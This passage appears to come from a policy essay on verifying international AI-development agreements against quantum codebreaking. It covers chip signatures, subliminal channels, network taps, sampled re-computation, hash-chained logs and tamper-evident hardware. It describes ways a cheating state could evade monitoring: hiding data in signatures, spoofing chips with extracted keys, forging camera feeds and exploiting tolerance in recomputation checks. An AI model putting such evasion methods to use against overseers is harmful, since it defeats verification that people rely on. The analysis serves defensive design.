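Later designs kept public-key signatures. In 1996 a Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended them for multilateral agreements and recommended that every critical monitoring station authenticate its data. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) described a device for monitoring nuclear warheads, called the Red Box, that combines public-key and secret-key methods, and a CRQC would defeat only the public-key part. The Red Box checks that data came from authentic equipment, signs the data and sends it to the host, which reviews it and forwards it to the monitor.

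### Messages hidden in signatures

The host also had reason to worry that the signatures could carry secret information. In 1978 the United States considered letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, according to Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*. The messages used for the count would have carried signatures that the Americans could not forge. But a signer who can choose among several valid signatures for the same message can use that choice to send hidden information. Ten bits would be enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos.

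*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed how to hide a message in an ElGamal signature, and the same method works with ECDSA. In the earlier small-curve example, a chip with private key 7 signed a report with fingerprint 26 and produced the signature (7, 17). Someone who knows the private key can calculate k = s⁻¹(e + rd) = 9 × 75, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 19. The chip was supposed to pick k at random, but it could have chosen 10 as a message. A host without the private key would see only a valid signature.

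A government that allowed foreign monitoring equipment into its data centres would have the same reason to object, because the equipment might openly report the size of a training run while leaking information about the model through its signatures. Verification therefore also has to protect the prover from the verifier, and each added signature gives an untrustworthy device another place to hide a message.

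### Authentication that no computer can break

A modern version of the 1972 design, with 256-bit AES keys, would resist a CRQC because it has no public key. But as in 1972, the monitor would be sure of the facts and unable to prove them to anyone else.

Some codes remain secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose a sensor reports either "quiet" or "explosion", followed by a tag of 0 or 1. Beforehand, the sensor's builder and the monitor secretly toss two coins, one to set the correct tag for "quiet" and the other to set the correct tag for "explosion". A host that intercepts "explosion, 1" and wants to send "quiet" instead has learned nothing about the tag for "quiet", so it will guess wrong half the time. With 20 coins for each possible message, a forgery would pass about once in a million attempts, however fast the host's computer.

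The parties can use each set of coins only once, and Simmons warned that such codes consume a very large amount of secret key. This is much less of a problem now, because modern versions need about 32 bytes of key per report. A sensor that reported every hour for ten years would use less than three megabytes.

Simmons also designed codes that let an arbiter settle disputes. The arbiter knows which messages the sender could have sent under the rules, while the sender and receiver each lack some of the secrets they would need to cheat. But the parties have to trust the arbiter, and rival states might not agree on one. With AI chips, the secret tags would also be inside hardware that the prover owns, and the prover might be able to extract them in a laboratory.

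### What AI verification measures depend on

Several proposed measures need no unforgeable signature, or could work without one if members were willing to give inspectors more access.

| Measure | What it mainly depends on | What a CRQC would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection and chip counts | Access to sites and a full record of chips made | Nothing, unless inspectors identify chips by their signatures |
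| Tamper-evident seals | Physical features that are hard to copy | Nothing to a passive seal, but an electronic one might send false reports |
| Network taps | Who built the tap and who can reach it | Nothing, if inspectors collect the records in person |
| A jointly built data centre | Joint checks of the building and hardware | Little inside, but it could expose data sent there by cable |
| Re-running sampled work | Hashes lodged in advance and a trusted place to compute | Little, if the prover hands over the hashes in person |
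| Signal-delay location checks | A secret key inside each chip | Defeat them, if the chips use elliptic-curve keys |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) compare two ways to track chips. Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed, or the chips could prove their locations remotely. Inspections could start immediately but require access to the buildings. Remote checks need no visits and don't have to reveal a chip's exact location, but they fail if anyone extracts a chip's private key, and would also fail if a CRQC calculated it.

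A location check could use a shared secret key instead of a public-key signature. An inspector would load the key into each chip, and the chip would use it to answer the timed challenge. A CRQC would not recover that key. The prover could still try to extract it physically, and the inspector's records would not be enough on their own to convince other countries.

Inspectors also could not count chips reliably just by reading their identities electronically. A prover that had recovered the keys of 1,000 H100s could install 1,000 cheap circuit boards that used those keys to pass as the chips, and use the real ones elsewhere. To detect this, inspectors could open a few servers or give the boards a timed calculation that only an H100 could finish fast enough. The prover could also forge signed video that cameras sent over the internet, but it could not easily forge recordings that inspectors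 collected from a sealed box.

Inspections depend on secrecy as well. A state that read the inspectors' email would know which site they planned to visit next and could move the forbidden work before they arrived. Inspectors could protect their plans with encryption keys delivered by courier, or make some decisions too late for the state to act on a leak. For example, they might roll dice inside the building to choose which servers to open.

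Physical checks can reassure a verifier in a way more chip reports cannot. In the earlier belief model, a verifier with slight doubts about the signatures still saw a 3.5% chance of cheating after one clean report. Four inspection visits that found nothing, each with an independent 50% chance of exposing a cheat, would lower that to about 0.2%. Visits to the same few rooms would not be independent, so inspectors would have to vary what they checked.

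### Taps and a shared data centre

Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. A fairly simple kind would be a network tap, which records what passes through a cable. Even if the tap could not decrypt the traffic, it could measure how much data moved between groups of chips.

This fits well with dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them, an idea that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. The slow links could carry text to and from users but not the large updates that chips exchange during training. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte per second. But Ansari cites research on training with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut this to less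 than six hours, so the limit might have to be very strict. Inspectors would also have to make sure no cable bypassed the tap.

In a jointly built data centre, both sides would check the hardware and watch the construction, and each could keep staff there. They would hardly need signatures to convince each other of what happened inside. Prover states should deliver sensitive data on encrypted disks instead of by cable, and send the key separately.

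Scher and Thiergart call shared computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and think states could verify detailed rules about data-centre computations after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Their estimate assumes that governments will invest in the necessary hardware, and none has publicly committed to doing so.

### Checking a sample of the work

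A prover could also show what its chips had done by letting the verifier repeat some of the work. During training, the prover saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and a record of the data used in between. It hashes each copy and gives the verifier the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the calculation in the shared data centre and compares the result with the next saved copy.

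The verifier needs to repeat only a small sample of the intervals. If 1% of the intervals are false and the verifier tests 300, the chance of finding at least one false one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 tests for the same chance. The prover must submit the hashes before it learns which intervals the verifier will test. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for only those intervals. Repeated results may differ slightly because chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to allow for small differences, and a clever cheat might exploit this allowance.

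Repeating declared work cannot reveal undeclared work, so the verifier also has to account for the remaining chip time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the prover accounts for 7 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 200,000 chip-hours could provide about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. This is about 3% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for a training run. But 35 data centres with similar gaps could together reach it within a month, so the verifier has to add up the gaps across the country.

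A CRQC would not help the prover find different weights with the same hash, but it could help the prover forge elliptic-curve signatures. In one scheme that Ansari reviews, the chips themselves send the hashes to the verifier under such signatures. If the verifier relied on the signatures to prove which chip had done the work, the prover could attribute permitted work to chips that were busy with something else. A physical chip count and the accounting of chip-hours would limit how much the prover could hide this way.

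### Logs that nobody can rewrite

Hashes can also protect records of the past. A data centre could keep a log in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. A toy version replaces the hash function with a simple rule: multiply the previous result by 3, add the new entry and keep the remainder after division by 101.

| | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | 12, giving 12 | 12, giving 12 |
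| Second entry | 40, giving 76 | 41, giving 77 |
| Third entry | 7, giving 33 | 7, giving 36 |

If the members exchanged 33 when the log was new, anyone could later see that the altered version did not match. A cheat could hide the change under this toy rule by also altering the third entry from 7 to 4, which brings the result back to 33. Nobody knows how to find such a second change for a real hash function such as SHA-256, and a CRQC would help little.

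The final hash is 32 bytes long however large the log is, so delegates could exchange printed hashes at a monthly meeting and each take copies home. A state that acquired a quantum computer in 2034 could forge signatures on reports dated 2031, but it could not add those reports to logs whose hashes its rivals had held for three years.

Such a log shows only that a record is old, and the record may have been false when the prover logged it. To protect members against false accusations, the agreement could also require the accuser and the accused to log every exchange within a day and report any disagreement immediately. An accuser could then no longer produce a year-old report that nobody had seen before. The accused might refuse to log a damaging report, but the refusal would start a dispute while inspectors could still examine the chip. This rule would also make old leaked reports harder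 to use, even genuine ones.

### Signatures built from hashes

Hash functions can also replace the mathematics of public-key signatures. In the simplest such scheme, the signer prepares 256 pairs of secret random numbers, one pair for each digit of a message's 256-digit binary fingerprint, and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers. To sign the message, the signer reveals the first number in a pair where the digit is 0 and the second where it is 1. A checker hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published list. A forger would have to work out an unrevealed number from its hash, which a CRQC cannot do in useful time. The signature takes up about eight kilobytes.

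Each set of numbers is safe for only one message. If the signer uses it twice, both numbers in many of the pairs become public, and a forger can combine them to sign something else. Practical schemes therefore join many sets under a single short public key. The US standard SLH-DSA, published in 2024, does this without requiring the signer to remember which sets it has used. If a chip had to remember this, a prover might cut the power or restore an old memory state to make it use the same set twice. SLH-DSA's smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, about three times the size of ML-DSA's smallest.

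Hash-based signatures would suit root keys and firmware updates particularly well, because the owner rarely signs and the key must last for decades. In the simple version, the signer also has no choice about which numbers to reveal, and so cannot hide a message of the kind that worried Simmons in the signature.

### Requiring more than one kind of signature

A verifier could require an elliptic-curve signature, an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based signature on the same report, and reject the report if any of them failed. A forger would then have to break all three methods. The three signatures take up about ten kilobytes in total, so 100,000 chips reporting every hour would produce about one gigabyte of signatures an hour, which is a manageable amount.

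The verifier must require all three, and no single attack should be able to break them all, so adding RSA to elliptic curves would not be enough.

If a rival had a 5% chance of secretly being able to break ML-DSA and a 1% chance of being able to break the hash-based method, and these chances were independent, it would have a 0.05% chance of being able to break both. They may not be independent, because an AI system that is very good at finding one kind of attack might also be good at finding others. Within about two months in late 2026, Anthropic found both a weakness in current cryptography and a theoretical attack on the mathematics of ML-DSA, although the attack on ML-DSA is far from practical.

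Requiring several signatures also does not protect against a prover that extracts all three private keys from the same chip. Simmons's arrangement would help, because each party would build and guard its own device. An AI agreement could combine the two ideas by placing three devices, each from a different member and using a different kind of signature, beside a rack of chips. The devices could authenticate only what they measured, such as network traffic and power use, and not what happened inside the chips.

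### Tamper evidence on the nuclear model

In April 2026 Ansari argued that hardware for AI agreements should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. An attack on tamper-evident hardware may succeed, but it leaves traces that inspectors can find. He takes this standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. As Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the agency verifies that they are not using declared facilities for weapons. The agency combines accounts of the material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

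Ansari ranks possible attackers in three tiers.

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Altering firmware or disguising forbidden work | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| Well-funded groups other than states | Measuring power use to extract keys, or disturbing the voltage to skip a check | The same |
| States | Editing circuits with ion beams, probing chips or planting weaknesses during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

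He accepts that a state with a specialised laboratory can defeat the protection on a single chip. He worries more about sabotage during manufacture, because a hidden flaw in the design could affect a whole production run, while editing thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state.

This is a sensible standard for physical attacks, and more realistic than expecting a chip to resist a government that owns it. But a CRQC does not fit the ranking well. Recovering a root key would compromise as many chips as sabotage at the factory and leave no mark on any of them. Ansari mentions quantum computing only as a long-term threat in a list of possible attacks. To apply his standard to a secret codebreaker, inspectors would have to look for evidence outside the chip, such as a registry that does not match a chip count or a sampled calculation that gives the wrong answer.

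Tamper evidence also helps only if somebody looks for it. If 1% of a data centre's chips had altered circuits, inspectors would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Some examinations involve cutting chips open, and destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million.

Seals can also be weaker than they look. Specialists who test security devices report in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that they often find measures that only appear to provide security, including in nuclear safeguards. They add that such measures may still deter some attackers for a while. A state planning to break an AI agreement would probably test copies of the seals first, so members should let independent experts attack the seals before relying on them.

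### Intrusion, cost and old chips

Governments may refuse the access that physical checks require. Signed chip reports became attractive partly because they were expected to keep foreign inspectors out of states' most sensitive buildings. Ansari thinks better engineering alone cannot resolve this conflict. But chip reports raise sovereignty problems too, particularly if a foreign regulator can switch the chips off. Scher and Thiergart also note that more physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Members could start with the less intrusive measures, such as counting chips and measuring traffic, which reveal much less about a model than copies of its weights do.

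Physical checks are also expensive because inspections need many trained people, and they cannot watch a site continuously. By contrast, Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network for remotely checking location by signal delay would cost less than $1 million over several years. Members will therefore be tempted to rely on remote checks and cut back visits. That would be reasonable for routine monitoring, but a verifier that stopped visiting altogether would lose its best protection against forged reports.

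Chips already in use are a harder problem. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Members could instead add protection around the chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years. Members could also use seals, cameras and network taps, which do not depend on the chip's design.

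If a chip's firmware can create a new signing key, inspectors could register that key in person. They would connect trusted equipment directly to the chip, watch it generate an ML-DSA key pair and record the public key. Trust in the new key would then not depend on the old one. At five minutes a chip, registering 100,000 chips would take one person about 8,300 hours, or between four and five years of work. This method could not repair an offline licence whose public key is in mask ROM, so members would have to count and seal those chips, or retire them.

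### If the replacement is broken too

A state that can secretly break elliptic curves might also have a secret attack on their replacements. New signature methods have failed before. J. M. Pollard broke the Ong–Schnorr–Shamir scheme, Simmons's most practical example, in the week after Simmons presented his work on hidden messages. Cryptographers have studied ML-DSA for much longer. Britain's cyber agency sees no reason for Anthropic's November attack to delay its adoption, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). This is good evidence that ML-DSA resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists secret ones.

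The agency also recommends cryptographic agility, the ability to change methods without rebuilding a system. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". But agility creates a risk for AI chips, because a chip that can accept a new signature method can also accept a malicious one if someone forges the signature on the update. Manufacturers should therefore protect the update key with a hash-based signature first, and preferably require a second kind of signature.

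Agility helps only once defenders know that a method has failed, and a state that had secretly broken it would try to keep them from finding out. Until then, members would have to rely on checks that a mathematical discovery could not defeat, such as chip counts, seals and sampled calculations in a building they had inspected together. A determined state might still bribe an inspector or hide a building, but it would need people, equipment and electricity, each of which would give other states another chance to notice.
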